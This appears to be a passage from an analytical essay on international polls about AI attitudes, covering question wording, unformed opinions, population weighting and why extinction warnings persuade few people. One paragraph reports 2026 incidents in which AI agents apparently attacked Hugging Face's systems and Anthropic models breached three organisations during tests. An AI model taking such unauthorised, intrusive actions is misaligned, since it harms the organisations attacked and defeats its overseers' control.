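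Ipsos attributes British nervousness partly to a lack of trust in AI and the companies behind it. Only 38 per cent of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with an average of 55 per cent across the 32 countries, and 37 per cent trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, compared with 47 per cent. But this distrust may be an expression of the same nervousness rather than its cause. People elsewhere may also have doubts, since an average of 63 per cent across the countries said they used AI tools they didn't fully trust, compared with 50 per cent in Britain.

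### What governments tell people

Many Asian governments present AI as a route to economic development, as Husan Chahal told the New York Times. None of these surveys tested whether this message has influenced public opinion in those countries. To find out, a researcher would need to know which messages people had heard and whether their views changed afterwards.

The American case also suggests that official enthusiasm for AI has a limited effect on public opinion. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development, yet Americans remain among the world's most worried about AI. Indians may be more influenced by their government, since many of them trust it to regulate AI, but so far this is a guess.

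## How far the answers depend on samples, wording and timing

In 2026 Gallup found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in Canada. A year earlier Pew had found that 45 per cent of Canadians were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The two pollsters' results for the Netherlands conflict in the same way, and so do their headlines about the world.

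Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when. Canada and the Netherlands help to separate these causes. Pew and Gallup both used national samples there. Gallup put its attitude questions only to people who had heard of AI, but this matters little because no more than a tenth of adults in either country told Pew they had heard nothing about it. The interviewers are also an unlikely cause, since Gallup was one of the three firms that directed Pew's interviews in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Most of the conflict between the two pollsters' results must therefore come from the questions.

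### A choice or a list

Pew asks people whether they are more excited or more concerned about AI. In its American survey, Pew randomized the order of those two answers, so the order can't explain why concern comes out ahead (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Gallup dropped a similar choice after its trial interviews, partly because participants had mixed feelings. Another reason, Lau and Nugroho explain, was that some wanted to give one answer for themselves and another for everyone else. A British participant wasn't worried personally but worried about jobs for people early in their careers. Others distinguished the present from the future, such as an Indian participant who thought AI might improve but could currently "even ruin lives". Gallup instead used separate yes/no questions, which let a Canadian report both excitement and worry without saying which is stronger.

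The words also differ in strength. Pew sets "excited", a strong word for how most people feel about software, against "concerned", which commits them to little. Gallup did roughly the reverse, since its positive feelings included curiosity and its negative ones were worry, sadness and anger. Curiosity is also a doubtful sign of approval, because people can be curious about things they think are dangerous.

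Whether positive or negative views come out ahead can depend on how one word is classified. An undated YouGov survey of 17 markets asked how people felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade, and 22 per cent said cautious, 17 per cent concerned, 16 per cent optimistic and 7 per cent excited. If each person picked one feeling, as the low shares suggest, negative answers lead positive ones by 39 per cent to 23 when "cautious" counts as negative, and trail them by 17 to 23 when it is left out.

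Gallup and Pew also described AI differently. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) describes AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. That description might well make a call-centre worker think about being replaced. Gallup's list of everyday uses sounds more like a description of a helpful product.

Gallup's list is better for measuring how many people are worried, because people can report worry without deciding whether it outweighs their hopes. Pew's question is better for measuring which way they lean. Neither pollster's headline is a neutral summary of global opinion. Stanford HAI reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent. The share who were nervous about these products also rose, to 52 per cent. A poll that offered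 only a choice between hope and worry could have missed one of these changes.

### People who have never heard of AI

Wording explains the Canadian results, but in poorer countries the results also depend on who answers. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 50 per cent of adults in high-income countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 27 per cent in middle-income countries. A median of 9 per cent in high-income countries and 28 per cent in middle-income countries had heard nothing at all.

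Business Standard reports that 13 per cent of respondents in India had heard a lot about AI, 29 per cent a little and 39 per cent nothing. The remaining 19 per cent apparently didn't answer even this question. These figures had barely changed since 2025. Awareness grew quickly elsewhere. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Nigerians who had heard a lot rose by 14 points in a year. In Bangladesh the share was still only 4 per cent.

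Gallup's attitude results leave out everyone who had not heard of AI. To convert one of them into a share of all adults, multiply it by the share who had heard of AI:

$$\text{share of all adults} = \text{share aware of AI} \times \text{share of aware adults who gave the answer}$$

Crónica gives Gallup's awareness figures for Brazil, Ecuador and Malawi. The last two columns are calculations, not survey results. They assume that in each country 72 per cent of aware adults felt something positive and 41 per cent something negative, which are Gallup's medians across all 37 countries.

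| Country | Aware of AI (%) | Positive, as a share of all adults (%) | Negative, as a share of all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 81 | 58 | 33 |
| Ecuador | 57 | 41 | 23 |
| Malawi | 12 | 9 | 5 |

On these numbers, Ecuadorians who feel positive about AI are not a majority. In Malawi, only 12 per cent of adults had heard of AI, so even if all of them feared it, they would be a small minority of the adult population.

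Restricting the questions to aware adults makes both hope and worry look more widespread than they are. But converting the results to shares of all adults multiplies both by the same number, so the restriction can't by itself explain why Gallup found more hope than worry.

Pew asked everyone, which creates a different problem because its results include the feelings of people who said they had heard nothing about AI. In 2025, 49 per cent of Kenyan adults said this, but only 10 per cent did not say how the increased use of AI made them feel. At least 39 per cent must therefore have described their feelings about AI despite saying they had heard nothing about it. The figure was at least 38 per cent in Indonesia and at least 25 per cent in Brazil.

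These respondents had just heard Pew's one-sentence description of AI, so they had something to react to. A Kenyan farmer who learns from it that machines are taking over human tasks may feel real concern, but a different description might have produced a different reaction.

### Unformed opinions

Survey researchers have argued about answers like these since the political scientist Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* in 1964. Converse examined surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He concluded that many people had no opinion on these subjects and had made one up to be helpful. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

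George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion on it.

Other scholars thought Converse was too hard on the public. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with settled views might interpret differently each time. John Zaller gave another explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind first. The wording of the question and the morning's news both affect which ones do.

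If Converse is right, a survey answer from someone who has never thought about AI carries almost no information, and better wording will not fix that. Zaller's account implies that people do have views, but that a single question brings only some of them to mind.

Gallup's trial interviews fit Zaller's explanation better, at least for people who have heard of AI. The woman who described herself as 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried had plenty of considerations, but she could report only one side in her answer. Gallup also found that many people who knew about AI but had never used it gave thoughtful answers. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. But Gallup interviewed only 48 people and planned to keep checking how well non-users understood the questions. Converse's explanation seems more likely for the Kenyans who had heard nothing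 about AI.

People often say they are unsure when a survey gives them that option. When Pew asked about AI's effect on jobs over the next 20 years, a median of 22 per cent in high-income countries and 34 per cent in middle-income countries were not sure. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that the share who were unsure reached about four in ten or more in some middle-income countries, and that opinion on AI "may still be taking shape". In India, 35 per cent were unsure about jobs and 39 per cent about whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor.

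Groups can also appear to disagree when one of them has more people without an opinion. In many middle-income countries, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to expect job losses, but Pew traces much of that difference to poorer and less educated people being unsure. The lower share of poorer people expecting job losses therefore does not necessarily mean that they were relaxed about AI.

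A national figure can stay stable even when many people change their views. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose only from 50 to 52 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026. It would have looked just as steady if a fifth of Americans had moved from concern to mixed feelings while another fifth moved the other way. Converse could detect such shifts because he had surveyed the same people more than once. Comparing each member's answers over time in Pew's American panel would allow a similar test.

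The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a more radical criticism in his 1972 lecture "Public Opinion Does Not Exist". He argued that pollsters assume everyone can have an opinion, all opinions carry equal weight, and people agree on which questions are worth asking. He thought the third assumption led people to mistake politicians' concerns for the public's. French pollsters asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and the protests of May 1968, but more than 200 in the next few years, because schools had become a problem for the government.

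The same criticism could apply to surveys about AI. A market trader in Dhaka who has never wondered how AI makes her feel is answering a question that matters to Gallup, Microsoft or an advocacy group. Bourdieu also objected to dropping people who give no answer, because the silence of poorer and less educated people can show who feels entitled to an opinion. On his view, analysts should report the 26 per cent of Indians who gave Pew no answer in 2025 as a finding, rather than hide them by giving percentages of "those with a view".

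But a question can matter to people who have never asked it. The trader may lose customers to an AI-driven competitor, and if the advocates are right, she may lose much more. Leaving her out of surveys until she raises the subject would give better-informed people even more influence. Bourdieu's argument is a better reason to present her answer as a first reaction than to never ask her.

### Agreeing, and being careful

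Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave one group of Americans the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 per cent agreed. About 57 per cent of another group agreed with the reverse statement. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Smith compared several multi-country surveys and found more acquiescence in countries where people put greater weight on loyalty to family and group.

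Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, is especially likely to affect questions that ask people to agree with a single statement about AI risk, and Gallup's yes/no questions about feelings. Pew's question is less prone to it because none of its answers is a yes. If people outside the West are more inclined to say yes, Gallup's figures overstate how many of them are happy or excited about AI, and also how many are worried. The Western countries still dominated Gallup's worry ranking, so acquiescence probably hides part of the gap in worry between them and other countries. But it might have inflated the enthusiasm elsewhere.

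In some countries people may also be afraid to criticise what the government supports. China and Vietnam, the two most optimistic countries in Gallup's survey, are both one-party states. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured how much Chinese respondents hold back. More than 90 per cent expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. When respondents gave only the number of items on a list that they agreed with, which hid their answer about the party, estimated support was between 50 and 70 per cent.

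Criticising AI is much less dangerous in China than criticising the Party, so fear should distort answers about AI less. Even if it inflated them by 40 points, the share of Chinese who told Gallup they expect AI to help their country would fall from 93 per cent to 53 per cent, still well above the American 36 per cent. Fear could therefore explain why the Chinese answers are nearly unanimous without explaining the whole difference from the United States.

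### Online panels and doorsteps

A survey can run online without relying on volunteers. Pew recruits its American panel by sending letters to randomly chosen addresses, and most members then answer online. But the response rate for Pew's June 2026 survey was 3 per cent, after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers to correct for this, but weighting works only if the people who take part resemble those in the same demographic groups who don't.

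The problem is worse when a pollster can reach only people who are online in a country where many are not. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online for Google in autumn 2025, in 21 countries including India and Brazil. Google has reported that 69 per cent of people in India were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. If those figures come from a similar online survey, comparing them with Pew's gives a rough estimate of how much the method matters. Pew's 2025 figures were 16 per cent in India and 10 per cent in the United States. Google's figure is 23 points higher than Pew's for Americans, who are nearly all online, so much of that difference is probably due to wording. For Indians it is 53 points higher. The extra 30 points may largely reflect the difference between Indians whom a pollster can reach online and those Pew interviewed at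 home. The comparison is crude, though, because the wording might affect Indians and Americans differently.

### Counting people instead of countries

Pew summarises its results with medians, so Hungary counts as much as India. To estimate what share of adults across all the countries is mainly concerned, we can weight each country by its adult population:

$$\frac{\sum_i N_i c_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of adults in country $i$ and $c_i$ is the share of them who are mainly concerned. The arithmetic below uses Pew's 2025 results for 25 countries and rounded estimates of adult population.

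| Country | Adults (millions) | Mainly concerned (%) | Concerned adults (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,020 | 19 | 194 |
| United States | 270 | 50 | 135 |
| Indonesia | 200 | 32 | 64 |
| Brazil | 160 | 48 | 77 |
| Nigeria | 115 | 24 | 28 |
| Other 20 countries | 810 | 34 | 275 |
| Total | 2,575 | 30 | 773 |

The weighted share who are mainly concerned is 30 per cent, compared with a median of 34. A critic of the advocates could fairly cite the lower number, but by the same calculation only about 15 per cent are mainly excited.

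India has about 40 per cent of the adults in these countries, so it largely determines the result. Without India, 37 per cent would be mainly concerned. Excluding everyone who gave no answer, many of them Indian, raises the 25-country figure from 30 to about 35 per cent. The apparent four-point drop in concern therefore comes mostly from how analysts treat Indians who didn't answer.

China isn't in the calculation because Pew did not survey it. With roughly 1.1 billion adults, it would count for even more than India. The weighted figure would fall to 24 per cent if 10 per cent of Chinese adults were mainly concerned, and rise to 33 per cent if 40 per cent were. Gallup did survey China, but its first release omits India. The two countries together have more than a third of the world's adults, so neither survey can support a claim about what people worldwide think. Gallup's fuller release in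 January 2027 may come closer to supporting one.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Pew finished its interviews in June 2026 and Gallup finished in July, so most respondents had answered before AI companies began disclosing a series of security incidents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an attack on its systems, and OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

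On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress. Public First began interviewing for Politico's poll the next day.

Politico's results may therefore partly reflect the news. On Zaller's account, a German who had just read about rogue AI agents would readily think of that story when a pollster asked about a pause. In a quieter month, she might have thought first of her work or her phone. Her September answer would be just as sincere, but it might not last. It is equally possible that the incidents changed people's minds permanently, in which case Pew's and Gallup's results now understate how worried people are. Repeating the same questions in a few months would help show which explanation is right.

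Timing also complicates comparisons between regions. The poll taken just after the news covered only Western countries, while the surveys that covered Asia, Africa and Latin America widely came mostly before it. Comparing the worried Germans in Politico's poll with the more positive Vietnamese in Gallup's exaggerates the difference if the Vietnamese have since heard the same news. Comparisons within a single survey avoid most of this problem, and both Pew and Gallup had found more worry in the West than elsewhere before the incidents became public.

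### What people say after hearing arguments

If many answers are first reactions, pollsters can give people information and time before asking them. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the subject in small groups, asks experts questions and then answers the questionnaire again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if it were better informed.

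Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum of this kind on AI chatbots with Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. Most participants accepted chatbots using past conversations or behaving in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it.

These participants sound more favourable towards AI than the Brazilians and Americans Pew interviewed in 2025, about half of whom were mainly concerned. Deliberation may have reassured the forum's participants. But the forum took place more than a year earlier, and participants were judging AI's impact so far, whereas Pew asked about the increased use of AI.

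At a later forum, people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Participants generally supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users had control and understood what was happening. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture over a standard version. In 2025 Stanford worked with several technology companies on a forum for Americans and Indians. These participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medicine and money, where they wanted a person to approve the agent's actions.

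People in rich and poor countries asked for fairly similar things when they had time to think. They wanted both to use AI and to keep control of it, and a survey question that makes them choose between concern and excitement can't record both wishes.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, uses a lighter method in its Global Dialogues, recruiting around 1,000 people online from some 70 countries for each round. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers. This lets them raise points the organisers hadn't thought of, which partly meets Bourdieu's objection. They have tended to trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. The rounds can't support comparisons between countries because they average only about 14 people from each.

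The Stanford forums are less useful for judging whether safety advocates speak for the public because they focused on products that people might use. Technology companies helped to organise them. Participants, including Brazilians, spent a weekend considering questions such as how much a chatbot should remember, but did not hear the case for or against halting the development of far more powerful AI.

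## What people fear most, and where extinction ranks

People who tell pollsters that AI worries them may be thinking of human extinction, their jobs or their children's relationships with chatbots. When pollsters ask about particular dangers, people in both rich and poorer countries often say they worry about work. Few people bring up extinction themselves, but more than half of adults in each of the six countries in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of it when asked about it directly.

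### Jobs and the gap between rich and poor

In 2026 Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. A median of 46 per cent expected fewer jobs and 9 per cent expected more. Australia, South Korea and the United States were among the most pessimistic countries, with around seven in ten adults or more expecting fewer jobs. The American share had risen by 7 percentage points in two years.

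The median share expecting job losses was 55 per cent in high-income countries and 36 per cent in middle-income ones, but people in middle-income countries were also much more likely to say they were unsure. Leaving out the unsure gives about 71 per cent in high-income countries and 55 per cent in middle-income ones. These figures are rough because medians don't strictly add up, but they suggest that most people with a view expect job losses in both kinds of country.

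People can expect AI to reduce jobs without fearing it. In about half of the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect fewer jobs, but in many countries they were also more optimistic about AI overall. In Canada, France, Sweden, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, young adults were more likely than people aged 50 and over to expect job losses.

Few people expect AI to reduce inequality. At most a quarter of adults in any country thought it would narrow the gap between rich and poor, and in 29 countries fewer than one in ten did. In South Korea, Australia, the United States, Greece and Canada, around four in ten or more expected the gap to widen. In many other places, large shares were unsure or expected little change.

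American liberals are 31 points more likely than conservatives to think AI will increase inequality. Americans are much less divided over extinction. Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A campaign about extinction might therefore keep support from both parties more easily than one about inequality, if it could get people's attention.

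AI safety campaigners have found the same everyday worries in their own polling. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists the public's top concerns as jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, unchanged from six months earlier. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* covers a King's College London survey in which 57 per cent expected AI to cause widespread unemployment and one in five expected civil unrest. These fears are serious, but people can hold them without believing that AI will escape human control.

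### AI among the world's other worries

Public First's survey of 15 countries, published in June 2026, is more encouraging for the advocates. The firm polled more than 18,000 people in Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

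In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that works on public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

The two results can both be right. AI could rank above immigration and still come below war, and people are more likely to name AI when asked about the next five years because they expect it to spread. Concern may also have grown during the year between the surveys. But although a third of respondents named AI "development" as a top concern, their answers don't show what they thought it would do to them.

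Some respondents had a fear similar to the advocates'. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. No other survey with broad coverage of Asia, Africa and Latin America comes as close to the advocates' subject.

However, people can mean several things by AI "taking control". In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, some participants saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, but they were talking about the economy and the people who run it. One participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" saw only dollar signs and wanted to "make everything AI". Someone who fears that software will decide whether she gets a mortgage might also say that AI is taking control, but she would mean a different danger from the one Geoffrey Hinton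 describes.

Zhang and Johnson do not say which countries' respondents talked about AI taking control, so their finding doesn't show whether that fear is mainly Western. They do compare countries on a broader question, whether AI will make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* likewise describes a worsening mood in the West and far more optimism in Asian and emerging markets.

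Americans have quickly become more pessimistic about AI. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that in 2024, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI would make society better and 34 per cent thought it would make society worse. By 2026 the shares were 31 and 40 per cent. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, optimists led by 4 points in 2025 and trailed by 13 a year later. Americans still expected AI to improve their own lives, by a margin of 5 points. Their leading worries were misinformation, deepfakes and job loss, so the country where safety advocates campaign hardest seems to be turning against AI mostly for reasons other than extinction.

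### Young people and "the dangers of AI"

Young people's answers to one survey complicate the idea that the West is worried about AI and the rest of the world is hopeful. In July and August 2025, the research firm GlobeScan asked 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories how serious various global problems were, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the results for Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey.

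In the United States, 40 per cent of young people called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 13 per cent in China. That difference fits the usual contrast, but the rest of the ranking doesn't. India tied with the United States at 40 per cent, Indonesia and South Africa were at 39, and Kenya was level with Australia at 34. Young people in Italy were no more alarmed than those in China, and the figures for the Netherlands, France and Sweden were all below 20 per cent.

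The median is 22 per cent across the 12 Western countries and 28 per cent across the other 21 places. On this measure, young people outside the West are slightly *more* likely to be alarmed.

The wording helps explain why GlobeScan's results look so different from Pew's. A young engineer in Bangalore who is thrilled by AI but thinks its dangers are very serious counts as alarmed in GlobeScan's survey but could tell Pew that she was equally concerned and excited. GlobeScan also asked about each problem separately, so respondents in some countries may simply have called most of them very serious. And the young people an online survey reaches in India or Kenya may have read more than others about what can go wrong with AI.

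Still, the GlobeScan result counts against the claim that only Westerners worry about AI. It is weaker evidence that the world fears extinction, because GlobeScan let respondents decide what the dangers were, and a 22-year-old looking for work may well think first of unemployment.

### Asking people to name the causes of extinction

One way to find out whether people think of AI as a threat to humanity is to ask about extinction without mentioning AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked adults in Britain on the online platform Prolific to list three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After quality checks, 1,452 respondents remained. A language model sorted their answers into categories, people checked the sorting, and the researchers weighted the results to match the British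 adult population.

Climate change came first, at 58 per cent. Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction followed at 42 per cent, then pandemics at 37 per cent and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes at 25 per cent. Only 9 per cent named AI or robots, about the same as natural disasters. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked a similar open question earlier, about 7 per cent of respondents in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands named AI.

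YouGov had asked the British a related question in 2023, but let them choose up to three causes from a list. In that survey 17 per cent chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it without a list.

The difference is larger than it looks, because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That should lower the figures for most causes on YouGov's list. To allow for this, the table multiplies the figures from Rethink Priorities' open question by two-thirds. It also combines nuclear weapons with war in general, because many people who wrote "war" probably had nuclear war in mind.

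| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 (%) | Same figure × 2/3 (%) | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, including nuclear war | 75 | 50 | 55 (nuclear war only) |
| Climate change | 58 | 39 | 38 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 25 | 29 |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25 | 17 | 20 |
| AI or robots | 9 | 6 | 17 |

The adjustment is crude, and the surveys were a year apart, but the adjusted open answers are close to the list results for most causes. AI is the exception, because almost three times as many people chose it from a list as would be expected from the open answers.

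Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons for the gap. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody suggests it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may already have thought of it but worry about looking silly until they see it on a pollster's list. The second reason would be better for the advocates, because open questions would then be missing people who already share their fear. But an anonymous online form gives people little reason to be embarrassed, so the first reason seems more likely to account for most of the gap.

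These figures predate the AI security incidents of summer 2026, and an open question might well produce more mentions of AI today. Answers to YouGov's list question suggest no steady rise before then. In August 2025, the share choosing AI or robots ranged from 9 to 16 per cent across nine Western countries, no higher than the British share in 2023.

### Why 9 per cent and 60 per cent can both be true

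The 9 per cent who name AI and the majorities who see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity come from different questions. The open question measures which causes of extinction come to mind first, on the assumption that extinction will happen. Respondents can therefore list three causes even if they think humanity is almost certain to survive the century, and people who are terrified of AI aren't counted in the 9 per cent if they put it fourth.

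A survey question that names the risk of extinction measures whether people find it believable once they consider it. That is much easier to satisfy than a question that requires them to raise the risk unprompted, but asking is fair because people may be unfamiliar with a real danger.

In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at about 15 per cent, though the most common answer was around 1 per cent. The median AI researcher in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave 10 per cent, for a question that also covered severe losses of control. Many people find it hard to put a number on an event they have never considered, and those who answer 15 per cent may mean only that they think extinction is unlikely but aren't sure.

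Advocates can fairly use the prompted answers to show that most people in several Western countries don't dismiss the danger. The open answers better show whether people were already worried about it before they were asked, and most apparently had other concerns.

This evidence is much thinner outside the West. Only Western publics answered the Politico poll, YouGov's list and the open questions in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. Pew and GlobeScan covered many other countries, but their questions don't separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment or fraud. Public First's respondents came closer to expressing a fear of extinction when they described AI taking control. These surveys therefore don't show whether people outside the West fear extinction from AI.

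### Which warning would make people act?

When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, loss of control can look as worrying as anything else. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about it. In the five countries the Seismic Foundation surveyed, 60 per cent were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

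The tie breaks when people have to choose. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 American adults to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

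Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in all. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, and the simplest way to score a message is

$$\frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

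A message that everyone likes best scores 1, one that everyone likes least scores −1, and one that people choose equally often as best and worst scores 0. This method prevents people from calling every message important, which they could do if they rated each one.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so the theme worked almost regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk did worst.

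The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The youngest adults may be more open to the advocates' message than older adults are.

The extinction messages may have had some effect despite their low score. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average about zero, and some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. The test shows that Americans found other warnings more compelling, but not how many would sign a petition about extinction if that were the only one on offer. Respondents also didn't have to sign anything, and calling a message compelling doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

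Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate could say about extinction. One unpopular message, about someone whose AI therapist left them doubting what was real, pulled down the average for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the phrasing. They may be right, but better-written messages might have kept extinction from ranking last.

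The result is more believable because its sponsors had little reason to want the AI safety community's central message to fail. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction from AI is a real danger and describe that community as "we".

### Why extinction might be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI sound far-fetched. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The paper acknowledges that no experiment has yet shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

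The first explanation fits poorly with the British survey. People who avoid thinking about death should be reluctant to discuss extinction of any kind, but respondents readily listed nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The third explanation fits better. Most people have lived through a pandemic and seen floods on the news, and schoolchildren learn about Hiroshima. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, moved its audience because millions of people still remembered bombed cities.

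Another, simpler explanation is that many people think AI is unlikely to kill them. They may see no need to act on a danger they consider remote, however well an advocate describes it. If that is the main obstacle, evidence about AI systems would do more to change their minds than better slogans would.

Online searches fit the idea that people respond to concrete cases. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, both in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. That coverage apparently prompted more searches about regulation than years of expert warnings had. Searches are a rough measure of concern, though, since people can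 worry about something without looking it up.

Job losses also have a weakness as a campaign theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a political issue. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore score well in testing because it describes what worries people, but still fail to get them to attend a meeting.

### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

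Some researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, accuse AI safety advocates of drawing attention away from those harms. If that were true, newspaper stories about extinction would make readers care less about the harms that most people already fear.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't change the analysis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate harms to society or its benefits. All of them then said how much various risks concerned them.

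Participants started out much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised their concern about those risks without lowering their concern about immediate harms.

This is consistent with the American message test, because a headline about extinction can raise concern a little and still be a poor way to get people to sign a petition. Together, the two studies suggest that advocates can make people worry more about extinction, but that people start out much less worried about it than about other AI risks.

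Hoes and Gilardi's result clears advocates of the charge that their warnings about extinction distract individual readers from AI's present harms. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. Because the experiment tested headlines, it can't settle the complaint from the official in Malawi, which was about a summit's agenda. It also can't show the effect of years of such headlines.

### Borrowed support or shared remedies?

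When Teresa, the bookkeeper in Valparaíso, worries about AI, she is thinking of jobs, children and fraud. If most people who worry about AI are thinking of the same things, an advocate who counts them as supporters may be claiming support that belongs to other causes.

Critics could also cite Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise campaigners to begin with harms that people already care about and then use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. A parent who joined a campaign because of chatbots might feel used on learning that the organisers had extinction in mind all along.

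Advocates argue that safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and transparency requirements with whistleblower protection would serve both purposes. A government that requires companies to test whether their chatbots encourage teenagers to harm themselves will need inspectors, laboratories and the power to delay a product. With these in place, it can also test whether a system tries to evade human control. Parents and advocates can support the same rules for different reasons without deceiving each other, as long as both say openly what they want.

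Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one cause. They don't claim the same will happen with AI. Politicians could respond to worried parents with age limits on chatbots and consider the matter settled, or technology companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

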